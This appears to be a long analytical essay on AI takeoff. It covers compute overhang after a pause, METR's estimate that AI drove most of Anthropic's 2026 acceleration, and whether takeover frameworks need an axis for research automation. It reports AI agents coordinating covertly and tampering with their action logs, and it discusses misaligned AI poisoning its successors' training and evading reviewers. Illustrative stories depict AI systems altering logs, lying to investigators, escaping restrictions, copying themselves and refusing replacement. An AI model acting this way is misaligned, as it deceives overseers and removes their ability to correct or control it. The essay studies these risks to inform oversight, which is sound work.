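During a three-year ban on training runs larger than today's, companies could keep buying chips at the usual rate and researchers could keep improving software with smaller experiments. When the ban ended, companies would have 64 times as much compute and three years of unused ideas. If they needed six months to train the next models, AI would make three and a half years of progress in half a year, seven times the usual pace, even if people did all the research.

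The best argument that a pause would lead to a sudden increase in compute is that chips would keep improving and companies would keep buying them. Millions of people already use AI, so demand for chips doesn't depend only on the next training run. A reader of *Against "argument from overhang risk"* gives the example of three new generations of chips during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last, so that the same money would buy 64 times as much compute. This is optimistic, because the fourfold figure comes from one comparison of two gaming cards. But even a smaller gain would come on top of the chips companies had bought during the pause. When the pause ended, society would have less time to find and fix problems at each level of capability.

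A pause would still delay dangerous AI. In the example, AI is less capable for three years than it would have been without the ban, and it ends up no more capable. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that people often don't say whether they think an overhang makes a pause harmful or only less helpful than it seems. The example supports only the claim that a pause is less helpful than it seems, unless a few months of very fast progress are dangerous enough to outweigh three extra years to prepare.

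Companies might also buy far fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train better models. Investors who doubted that a ban would end soon would have little reason to finance the largest data centres. The essay also cites the chip shortage of 2023 as evidence that a pause wouldn't remove every obstacle to superintelligence. The reader concludes instead that a pause would give supply time to catch up. A shortage shows that few chips are idle now, but it is weak evidence of how many would be idle in three years.

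Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument as a reason to build AI quickly. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that growing more AIs as early as possible doesn't solve the problem of aligning them. They also note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the argument in 2023 and then rushed to build far more hardware, which would make any overhang larger. This is a fair criticism of Altman, but it doesn't show that an overhang wouldn't occur.

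The main disagreement is over whether companies would catch up after a pause or simply carry on from where they had stopped. *Cruxes for overhang* puts the answer "somewhere in the middle". It probably depends on what people pause:

- If they pause only the largest training runs, chips and software keep improving, and companies could catch up quickly.
- If they also stop making more AI chips, only the software improvements accumulate.
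- If they stop most AI research as well, progress would resume at roughly the old pace.

A ban limited to training would now leave much of the demand for chips in place, because companies use so many to serve customers. The overhang argument is therefore strongest against this kind of pause, which is also the easiest to imagine. But governments could reduce the surge by gradually raising the permitted size of training runs. A short pause would also create little overhang. For example, Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks could lead to about six weeks of catching up.

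Cheating on a pause could also reduce the overhang, because companies would use some of the compute before the pause ended. One reader of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* compares a pause to the limits on warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Britain exploited a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually left the treaty.

### When AI designs and builds the chips

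So far, people have been supplying the extra compute. AI could also help to produce it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, distinguish three feedback loops and make rough estimates of how far each could go:

| Feedback loop | What AI does | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better algorithms, data and training methods | About 10 trillion times |
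| Chip technology | Designs better chips and the machines that make them | About 1 million times |
| Chip production | Builds more chips, with the help of robots | About 100,000 times on Earth |

The estimate for chip technology is based on a physical limit on how little energy a computation can use. Ordinary chips could in principle do about 3 million times as much computation per joule as today's, though current types of design would probably reach only about 200 times. The estimate for production assumes that AI's share of the world's electricity could grow 100-fold and that solar power could increase the energy people capture 3,000-fold.

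These limits are so distant that they are almost no help in estimating speed. Even on the lower figures in the table, the two hardware loops together have room for roughly 20 more years of fourfold annual growth in compute. Both loops are slower than the software loop because new chips have to be manufactured. Chip technology could probably improve faster than chip production could grow, because existing factories can make many new designs. A large increase in production would need new factories, power plants and perhaps many robots. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a much faster rate of growth would require dramatic changes in the economy.

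Even if the hardware loops sped up, the degree of automation in AI research might not rise. For example, people might still do 80% of AI research while AI systems at chip companies design far better chips, so that compute grows 32-fold in a year instead of fourfold. Overall progress would then be 1.75 times as fast if software is unaffected, and could approach 2.5 times as fast if that growth continues and software keeps up with it.

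AI did the work that caused the acceleration, but someone who measured only f would record 20% and wrongly conclude that people had caused it. To detect AI's role, they would also have to measure how much of the work AI does at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which supplies the chipmaking machines.

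## How the acceleration of 2026 has been attributed to AI and to other causes

Anthropic's models improved faster in 2026 than before. Over the same period, Claude took over more of the research, the company hired more researchers and used more chips, and people found new training methods. Any of these could have produced the same trend in benchmark scores, so the trend alone is not enough to identify the cause.

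For progress to accelerate, some input has to grow faster than it used to or become more productive. Steady growth isn't enough, because it is already part of the old trend. If a company has always doubled its research staff every year, the doubling may have been just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. To measure AI's contribution, we need to know how fast the company would have progressed if AI had helped no more than before and everything else had happened as it did. This has to be estimated, because nobody can observe it directly.

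Epoch AI had the same problem explaining the acceleration of 2024, because within a few months companies had begun to use more compute to run models, to rely more on reinforcement learning, and to train models that reason before they answer. On three measures of capability, reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models, but a fourth measure showed no acceleration. AI agents, however, were too weak in 2024 to be a likely cause.

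### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to explain the recent acceleration is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

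Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, including measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the training compute used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, as Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The part of the evidence that METR could publish comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

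| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

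METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would be a reason to prefer the figure based on Anthropic's models alone.

Well-specified tasks are ones that a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that METR warned the speed-up might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define.

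Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

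According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's report found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this finding, which may be the report's most important because every argument for a slow takeoff after automation depends on some bottleneck.

### How METR reached its figure of 80%

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI would have added 0.8 years of progress per year and other causes 0.2.

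METR was confident only in ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Faster growth in compute for experiments could still be a cause, because it could speed up software progress without changing the size of training runs.

The people interviewed gave different explanations. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share and that METR had no decisive evidence about it. The 80% is therefore a judgement by people who saw confidential data, and nobody can reproduce it from the public text.

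Hiring can explain an acceleration only if companies began to hire faster or to hire better researchers. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows 1.5-fold to 2-fold a year. Tadepalli's estimate of past growth at leading companies was higher, at about 2.4-fold a year. If both figures are right, growth has slowed, and hiring helps explain the acceleration only if the new researchers were unusually good. But dprkay also points out that one Anthropic researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

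Another way to check the 80% is to start from uplift and work out how much acceleration it should cause. Three figures are available for Anthropic:

- Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from the eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree with the analysis.
- Staff gave a median estimate of 4 times in March 2026.
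- In informal Slack polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

Greenblatt's formula, with a labour weight of 0.55 and software responsible for two thirds of progress, converts these into a pace:

| Uplift | Implied pace of AI progress | AI's share of a doubling |
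|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | About 30% |
| 4 times | 1.75 times | About 75% |
| 12 times | 3 times | More than all of it |

METR's 80% corresponds to an uplift of about 4.2 times, well within this range. But the range is wide enough to also fit a much smaller role for AI.

METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 but a much smaller one by October 2026. If the pace was 1.9 times the old one throughout, and other causes supplied half of the extra speed at the start and a fifth at the end, then their contribution fell from 0.45 to 0.18 years of progress per year while AI's rose by the same amount. This could happen if, for example, a new training method brought a burst of easy gains that then ran out, but it would be surprising for the two changes to cancel so closely. The pace may instead have kept rising during 2026, which a single straight-line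 fit would not show. dprkay suspects this, and guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of the year and reached twice the old pace only recently.

### Two explanations that rely less on AI

The acceleration could be the same one that OpenAI had in 2024, reaching Anthropic later. nostalgebraist made this argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR published its assessment. The best score on the capabilities index began to rise faster in 2024 because of OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's trend did not change. Anthropic's trend then steepened in late 2025, also by a factor of about 2. If AI agents caused this second break, one might expect the industry's best models to be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company has sped up once. The simplest explanation would be that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning doubled the pace at both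 companies, but later at Anthropic.

This is a serious objection because METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic would not yet have had the full benefit of the new method. It also fits METR's view that other causes mattered a lot in late 2025. But it doesn't explain why METR thought AI had become the main cause after seeing measurements of Anthropic's reinforcement learning.

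If Anthropic sped up because it adopted the same method as OpenAI, only later, its pace should now be faster but steady, since OpenAI's trend was roughly straight after its break. If AI is the main cause, Anthropic's pace should keep rising as the models improve, and OpenAI should speed up again.

An industry-wide trend is less useful for this comparison because it can steepen even if no company speeds up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the example of revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total revenue grew at a faster rate as Anthropic's share increased.

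The second explanation is that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump. Mowshowitz says one can argue from the public models alone that there was a single step at Mythos and no other change of pace. That is hard to maintain given the unreleased models, which continue to improve faster than the old trend. But part of the rise may still be a jump. When dprkay allowed for both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the steeper trend began ten weeks later, once staff had had time to use the model in their research. These are one person's fits to a few noisy scores, but they show that a jump could account for about a third of the apparent change in pace.

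### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of advanced models, treats the speed of progress and its cause as separate conditions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold for dramatic acceleration when two things are true:

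1. It observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The change is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic would not meet this threshold if people caused the doubling, or if nearly complete automation left the pace unchanged. The conditions set no minimum for f, so Anthropic could cross the threshold while people still led most of the research.

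In its public statements, Anthropic has come closer to saying that it has crossed the threshold. In its August 2026 risk report, it said that AI made research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete evaluations were now too easy to register improvements. In the document for its stock market listing, around the start of November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

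The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2 times, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though an overall acceleration above 2 times also seemed plausible to Anthropic. From the figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

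METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra goes further and thinks Anthropic has now met both conditions for dramatic acceleration. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

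The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to measure, so the disagreement depends largely on how one reads the policy. The second condition requires only that AI's role be plausible, and a tentative estimate of 80% seems enough for that. The first condition is harder to judge because it concerns overall capabilities, whereas METR measured well-specified tasks. It also compares the present pace with the fastest earlier one, so if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, doubling it may not be enough. The evidence that AI is plausibly the cause is therefore stronger than the evidence that the pace has doubled in the sense the policy requires.

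In May, METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking acceleration before full automation. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, because other evidence showed that the model could not automate research. It said it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence.

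METR's later findings support its point that AI research can accelerate before it is fully automated. By October, Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, even though AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger uplift for researchers:

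1. Training compute has not grown faster than before, so software must account for the whole acceleration. Software progress would then have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.
2. Research also needs compute for experiments. If labour and compute have equal weight, the uplift has to be the square of the speed-up in software progress, or about 4 to 9 times.
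3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's very uncertain estimate for today is about 10 times.

This is close to the factor of 12 that staff reported. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which each researcher experiences ten days for every day that passes outside. If better AI then makes researchers faster still, the acceleration compounds, and a naive extrapolation, she writes, implies superintelligence within a year.

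How much progress a year would bring depends on how quickly the pace rises. Starting from twice the old pace, the totals are:

| What happens to the pace over the next year | Progress in that year, at the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| It stays the same | 2 years |
| It doubles once | 2.9 years |
| It doubles every six months | 4.3 years |
| It doubles every three months | 10.8 years |

The pace of progress took roughly a year to double the first time. If it doubles again over the next year, superintelligence would arrive within that year only if it was less than three years away at the pace before the first doubling. If it was ten years away at that pace, the pace would have to double about every three months for superintelligence to arrive within the year.

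For the acceleration to compound without help from other inputs, each point on the capabilities index must increase research by roughly 10% to 15%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The staff estimates of uplift rose from fourfold in March to twelvefold in October. On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year, or about 17 points over those seven months. The estimated uplift therefore rose by about 7% per point.

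That is too little even if research sped up as much as the staff did. The calculation is crude because the two polls asked different questions in different ways. Growth in compute and staff could also keep progress accelerating for a while. But the polls that make Cotra's figure of 10 look credible don't support the rapid compounding that her extrapolation depends on.

A shortage of compute for experiments is the clearest way the extrapolation could fail. If labour and compute have equal weight and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.7, a 12-fold uplift would make software progress 2.5 times as fast. Overall progress would then double if software accounts for two thirds of it, which matches Anthropic's reported position. But under the same assumptions, even unlimited AI labour would make software progress only 5 times as fast and overall progress 3.7 times as fast.

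Cotra explains nearly the same figures by assuming that σ is 1 and that ideas have become harder to find. Under those assumptions, there is no fixed ceiling. Today's uplift and pace are therefore consistent with Anthropic being either at the start of an explosion or already halfway to a limit. METR found no bottleneck, which is some evidence against a limit that low, but the details are redacted.

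Superintelligence might also arrive later than the extrapolation suggests because only people can do some of the work. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures on automation and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If superintelligence arrived within a year of Cotra's essay, it would come before then, while people were still doing some of the research. If the acceleration is confined to tasks that are easy to grade, AI could become extraordinarily good at those without becoming superintelligent in general.

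### Data that would separate the causes

Each explanation for the acceleration predicts something different in a company's records:

| Main cause | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Help from AI | Software progress speeds up some months after staff get each stronger model, and most in the teams that use it most. |
| A new training method | The pace rises once and levels off, and other companies see a similar rise when they adopt the method. |
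| More compute for experiments | Research compute grows faster than it used to, and progress speeds up even in teams that use little AI. |
| Hiring | The number or quality of researchers rises faster than before. |
| One larger model | Scores jump once, and the trend afterwards is no steeper than before. |

Some of these records exist. METR knew when most Anthropic employees got access to each unreleased model, so it can compare those models with the ones Anthropic released. Estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful because they exclude gains from larger training runs. Anthropic redacted these estimates, but it could publish them once they were less valuable to competitors.

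An experiment would be more convincing than records and would measure uplift much better than a poll. A company could give each new model to randomly chosen research teams several weeks before other teams, then compare how quickly the two groups complete projects of similar difficulty. However, teams share code and results, so the groups wouldn't be fully separate, and a few weeks is too short to see an effect on the next model. Researchers would still have to estimate how much finishing projects sooner speeds up progress.

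Measures other than benchmarks would help too. In an August 2026 study for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. Such records don't depend on which tasks a benchmark includes, but discoveries could surge because people are using existing models more rather than because models are improving faster.

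The pace is also getting harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to test. If new tests don't keep up, a company's progress could double again without any clear change in its scores.

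## Does automation need its own axis in takeover frameworks?

Clarke and Martin compare takeover scenarios by speed, by how many AI systems take over, and by how those systems came to be misaligned. Adding an axis for automation would mean recording, for every scenario, how much of the AI research is done by AI. That is worth doing if automation passes four tests:

1. It can vary while speed, the number of systems and their alignment stay the same.
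2. When it varies in this way, people should expect a different kind of takeover, or a different chance of one.
3. People can observe it, at least roughly.
4. It tells people enough to justify a more complicated framework.

A takeover framework needs a separate axis for automation only if automation can vary independently of takeoff speed and that variation affects a takeover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, uses similar tests. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if, among other things, it could plausibly cause severe harm, it can be measured, and the harm would be new.

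### Similar speeds with very different automation

Two real accelerations suggest that the degree of automation can vary while speed stays about the same. In 2024, the best score on the capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast as before. Anthropic's best score did the same after October 2025, but AI did far more of the research in that case.

One of these figures covers the whole industry and the other a single company, and neither acceleration was large enough to count as a takeoff. Still, someone who knew only that progress had nearly doubled could not have worked out how much of the research AI was doing.

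More automation probably makes fast progress more likely, but variables don't have to be statistically independent to have separate axes. Clarke and Martin's existing variables are related too. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which describes a 2021 model of how takeoff could go, assumes that a sudden jump makes it much more likely that one project will be ahead of all the others. A framework still needs both speed and the number of systems, because some scenarios, such as "Flash economy", are fast and involve many systems.

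### What automation changes when speed stays the same

Two companies could each make two years' worth of progress per year, with people doing most of the research at one and AI systems doing nearly all of it at the other.

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues described faster progress and weaker oversight as separate effects of automation. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. At the automated company, AI systems may produce far more code and experiments, with fewer people left to check them. So the gap can widen even if progress is no faster than at the other company.

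Automation could also narrow the gap. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor the agents continuously, which human employees would not accept. Researchers who no longer write code could use the time to check it, but they could also use it to make AI more capable. A company that can oversee its research may still decide that the oversight isn't worth it.

Some evidence suggests that people's attention is not keeping up. In the public AI projects studied in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, the typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in mid-2026 than in early 2024. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate on changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spread them over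 almost three times as much code. This calculation is rough, and AI may use more lines to do the same thing, but the result is what one would expect if the amount of code grew and the time people had to review it did not.

Staff at the leading companies describe something similar. OpenAI's Daniel Selsam says he barely looks at raw code anymore. An Anthropic employee says that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

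AI reviewers can take over much of this checking, and they may well catch more bugs than a tired person would. But if the reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote the code, it may miss the same mistakes. If that model is misaligned, the reviewer may also let a deliberate flaw through.

Automation also affects how much human expertise remains. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, and were not significantly faster on average. The experiments tested people learning something new, so they are better evidence about the next generation of researchers than about today's experts.

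Expertise takes time to disappear. A company that automated its research six months ago can still call on people who remember how everything works. After ten years, most of them will have left or forgotten. The danger of losing expertise is therefore greater in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, although people usually assume that faster takeoffs are more dangerous.

The most serious difference between the two companies may be what a misaligned AI system could do to its successors. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues warned that such systems could "poison" the development of later ones. At the automated company, AI systems write the training data, build the tests that reward a new model during training, and decide whether it is safe, so a misaligned system could alter any of these. At the other company, people do this work, and a misaligned system would have to get its changes past them.

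Nobody has caught an AI system poisoning a successor in this way during real development. But in the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through an improvised message board when they were supposed to work separately, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. They were not building a new model, but agents that did the same in a training pipeline would be very hard to oversee.

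Poisoning also complicates Clarke and Martin's alignment variable. A successor could be outer or inner misaligned because an earlier AI system interfered with its training. If people found the wrong objective but not the interference, they might correct the objective and leave the system that chose it in charge of the next training run. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports a related worry at Anthropic that rare cases of misalignment could compound in fully automated development, "growing more frequent but less understood".

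Automation also affects what a thief could gain by stealing a model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a similar cost. Google recommends stronger security for models that meet the automation threshold. It expects acceleration to come partly from how people have built models into their work, so someone who stole only the model would benefit less. But if the stolen model could replace whole research teams, a thief with enough chips could use it to do those teams' work.

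### What speed changes when automation stays the same

Now suppose that AI does 90% of the research at both companies, but each year one company makes one year of progress and the other makes six.

The faster company leaves much less time to respond. METR spent about 11 weeks on its assessment of Anthropic. During an assessment that long, the slower company would make 11 weeks' worth of AI progress and the faster one about 15 months' worth, so the findings about the faster company might describe models no longer in use.

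AI can speed up some responses more than others. Chan and colleagues expect that defences against hacking may keep pace with attacks, because both are mostly digital. With diseases, AI might help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

Speed also affects how many warnings people get. There may be a range of abilities at which AI systems can cause visible harm but cannot yet take over. If the slower company crosses this range in three years and the faster one in six months, people have less time to see accidents and learn from them at the faster company.

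More warnings don't guarantee better decisions. A company might fix only the behaviour that people noticed and end up with systems that hide it better. A series of small disasters could also weaken the institutions that would have to prevent a large one. But a slower pace still gives people a better chance, because they can learn only from accidents that have already happened.

Finally, faster progress can turn a small lead into a large one. A rival three months behind the faster company is behind by a year and a half of progress at the earlier pace, compared with three months for a rival equally far behind the slower company. The lead would be smaller if rivals could copy improvements as quickly as the leader made them. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* suggests that fast takeoffs make copying harder, partly because a leading company would gain more from using its discoveries than from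 selling them, and so have more reason to keep them secret.

Automation and speed can also multiply each other's effects. Suppose that each new generation of AI has a probability p of carrying a dangerous flaw that nobody catches, and that a company produces n generations a year. The chance of at least one such flaw in a year is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Automation affects p, because it changes who does the checking. Speed affects n, if faster progress means more generations and not just larger improvements. With invented numbers, the chance is:

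| | 2 generations a year | 10 generations a year |
|---|---|---|
| People catch most flaws (p = 1%) | 2% | 10% |
| People catch fewer flaws (p = 5%) | 10% | 40% |

Two of these companies face a risk of about 10%, but one could reduce it to 2% by improving its checks and the other by slowing down. The calculation assumes that flaws in different generations are independent. If one model can plant flaws in the next, p may rise with every generation.

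### Two illustrations

The following stories are illustrations, not forecasts. In each, a single AI system takes over after its training gives it a goal that nobody intended.

In the slow story, a company has automated all its AI research, but a shortage of compute for experiments keeps progress at its pre-automation pace. Over four years, the company cuts its research staff from 2,000 people to 100, who read summaries written by AI. In the second year, the system that selects training data starts to favour examples that will give its successors its own unintended goal. The AI systems that test each new model share that goal and report no problem. In the fourth year, an employee notices that an agent has altered a log. The company asks its AI systems to investigate, and they blame a software bug. Nobody left on the staff knows the training process well enough to check. By the eighth year,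 governments and companies rely on these systems to run factories, power grids and much of their security. The systems then refuse to be replaced, and people no longer have a practical way to make them comply.

In the fast story, 40 people discover a much better way to train AI. They do 90% of the research themselves and understand every part of the code. Capabilities advance by five years' worth of progress in eight months. In the seventh month, two researchers notice that the new system behaves differently when it seems to think nobody is watching, and they understand at once how serious this is. But the closest rival is only three months behind, the directors disagree about whether to stop, and the government has no plan for such a case. The company restricts the system's internet access and keeps training. Three weeks later, the system gets around the restrictions, copies itself to other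 data centres and uses hacking and persuasion to take control, without needing to corrupt a successor.

Speed alone distinguishes these stories, but it would be a poor guide to preventing either takeover. Someone who knew only that the first takeoff was slow would expect people to have plenty of chances to correct the problem. People do have eight years, but they can no longer see what needs correcting. Someone who knew only that the second was fast might try to stop it by limiting automated research, which would make almost no difference.

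| Precaution | Slow and fully automated | Fast and led by people |
|---|---|---|
| Keep enough experts to check the research | Could expose the altered training data in the second year | Doesn't help much, because the experts already found the problem |
| Limit how much research AI may do | Makes it much harder for AI to corrupt its successors | Has almost no effect |
| Prepare to halt training within days | Of little use until somebody sees a reason to halt it | Could prevent the takeover |

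### Measuring automation separately from speed

Of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed in March, ten track the extent of automation and five track AI progress. All five that track progress also track automation, so they can't easily separate the two. But another five track automation without tracking progress:

- how far companies rely on AI in their most important research decisions
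- how researchers spend their time
- how a company divides its compute among different research activities
- how much of its research budget goes to compute
- what AI systems may do without a person's approval

Companies already have much of this information, but outsiders usually don't, because existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify what to report.

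An axis for automation also has to specify how much help from people still counts as automation, because a single percentage can mislead without that definition. In August 2026, AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, and it either led or collaborated with people on over 90%.

On the scale Anthropic used, AI "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the results. A person can approve work without understanding it, so even a rating of "leads" doesn't show whether anyone understands the work.

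*Comprehension Audits* proposes a more direct test. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If those people couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the research. If staff could no longer explain a quarter of a company's projects, auditing 17 projects at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If they could no longer explain only 5%, it would take 90 audits for the same chance. No company has tried this yet, so nobody knows how well auditors could distinguish real understanding from last-minute preparation.

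If speed can have an axis, poor measurement is not a good reason to leave out automation, because speed is hard to measure too. Even METR's estimate for Anthropic had a wide range. OpenAI has a threshold for AI that makes a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or say how many months are enough.

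### The case against a separate axis

Automation may speed up progress, but it also affects who checks the work and what a misaligned system can reach. A framework that includes speed therefore doesn't fully account for how automation affects a takeover. Similarly, alcohol makes some drivers go faster, but it also slows their reactions, so the police want to know whether a driver was drunk even if they already know how fast the car was going.

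Automation and speed may also rarely differ as much as they do in the illustrations. If nearly every fast takeoff involves heavy automation and nearly every slow one doesn't, a fourth axis would mostly duplicate the speed axis. But smaller differences can still matter. Suppose two companies both triple their pace, with AI doing 60% of the research at one and 99% at the other. Both are fast and heavily automated, but people at the first company have a much better chance of noticing a flaw because they still do 40% of the work.

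The objection from current events is more convincing. AI already does so much of the work at the leading companies that a fast takeoff there could hardly begin with little automation. This makes a human-led breakthrough much less likely than it was in 2021, but two versions of it remain possible. A small group could develop a method so unusual that existing AI is little help with it. Or governments could restrict automated research, and people might still find a better method or get much more compute. A rule meant to prevent an intelligence explosion could therefore raise the chance that a fast takeoff, if one happened, would involve little automation.

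Even if that case disappeared entirely, the amount of automation would still vary between companies. The useful distinction would no longer be between people doing the research and AI doing it, but between three levels:

1. People direct the work and AI helps.
2. AI leads the work, and people understand and check it.
3. AI leads the work, and people approve it without understanding it or don't check it at all.

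This suggests a different objection, that the axis should measure human oversight instead of automation. Two companies could both automate 95% of their research, but one might require its staff to understand the results while the other did not. If the danger comes from weak oversight, it seems odd to record automation, which is one of the causes of weak oversight, instead of recording oversight itself.

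Oversight would probably be the better axis for judging whether people would notice a flaw, if they could measure it well. For now, a company can count the tasks it gives to AI much more easily than it can measure what its staff understand. The degree of automation also shows how many opportunities AI systems have to alter their successors, even at a company with careful human reviewers. It is therefore a useful substitute measure, as long as nobody treats a low degree of automation as proof of good oversight.

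### The 2021 model already separates jumps from self-improvement

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* already distinguishes fast progress from AI that improves itself. It describes a model in which each important question about takeoff is a node in a diagram. One node represents whether there will be an intelligence explosion. Another represents whether there will be a sudden jump in capabilities "without self-improvement", around the time AI becomes able to do almost all economically useful thinking.

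The model includes three ways such a jump could happen:

- Only a few breakthroughs remain, so each is a large step. "Few" means at most two new paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs.
- The last piece makes all the others work. For example, a simulation of a human brain that is 99% complete might have nothing like 99% of a person's abilities.
- Capabilities suddenly start to rise much more steeply with compute.

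A hardware overhang would make any of these jumps larger. In the model, an overhang isn't enough to cause a jump by itself, because AI developers might use up the spare chips gradually as their systems improved.

The two nodes give four combinations. The people who built the model placed some well-known views in them as follows:

| | Intelligence explosion | No intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
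| Sudden jump without self-improvement | Yudkowsky | None of the views they considered |
| No such jump | Christiano | Hanson, sceptics |

The empty combination is close to the fast, human-led case. The model had a place for it four years before Byrnes made his argument.

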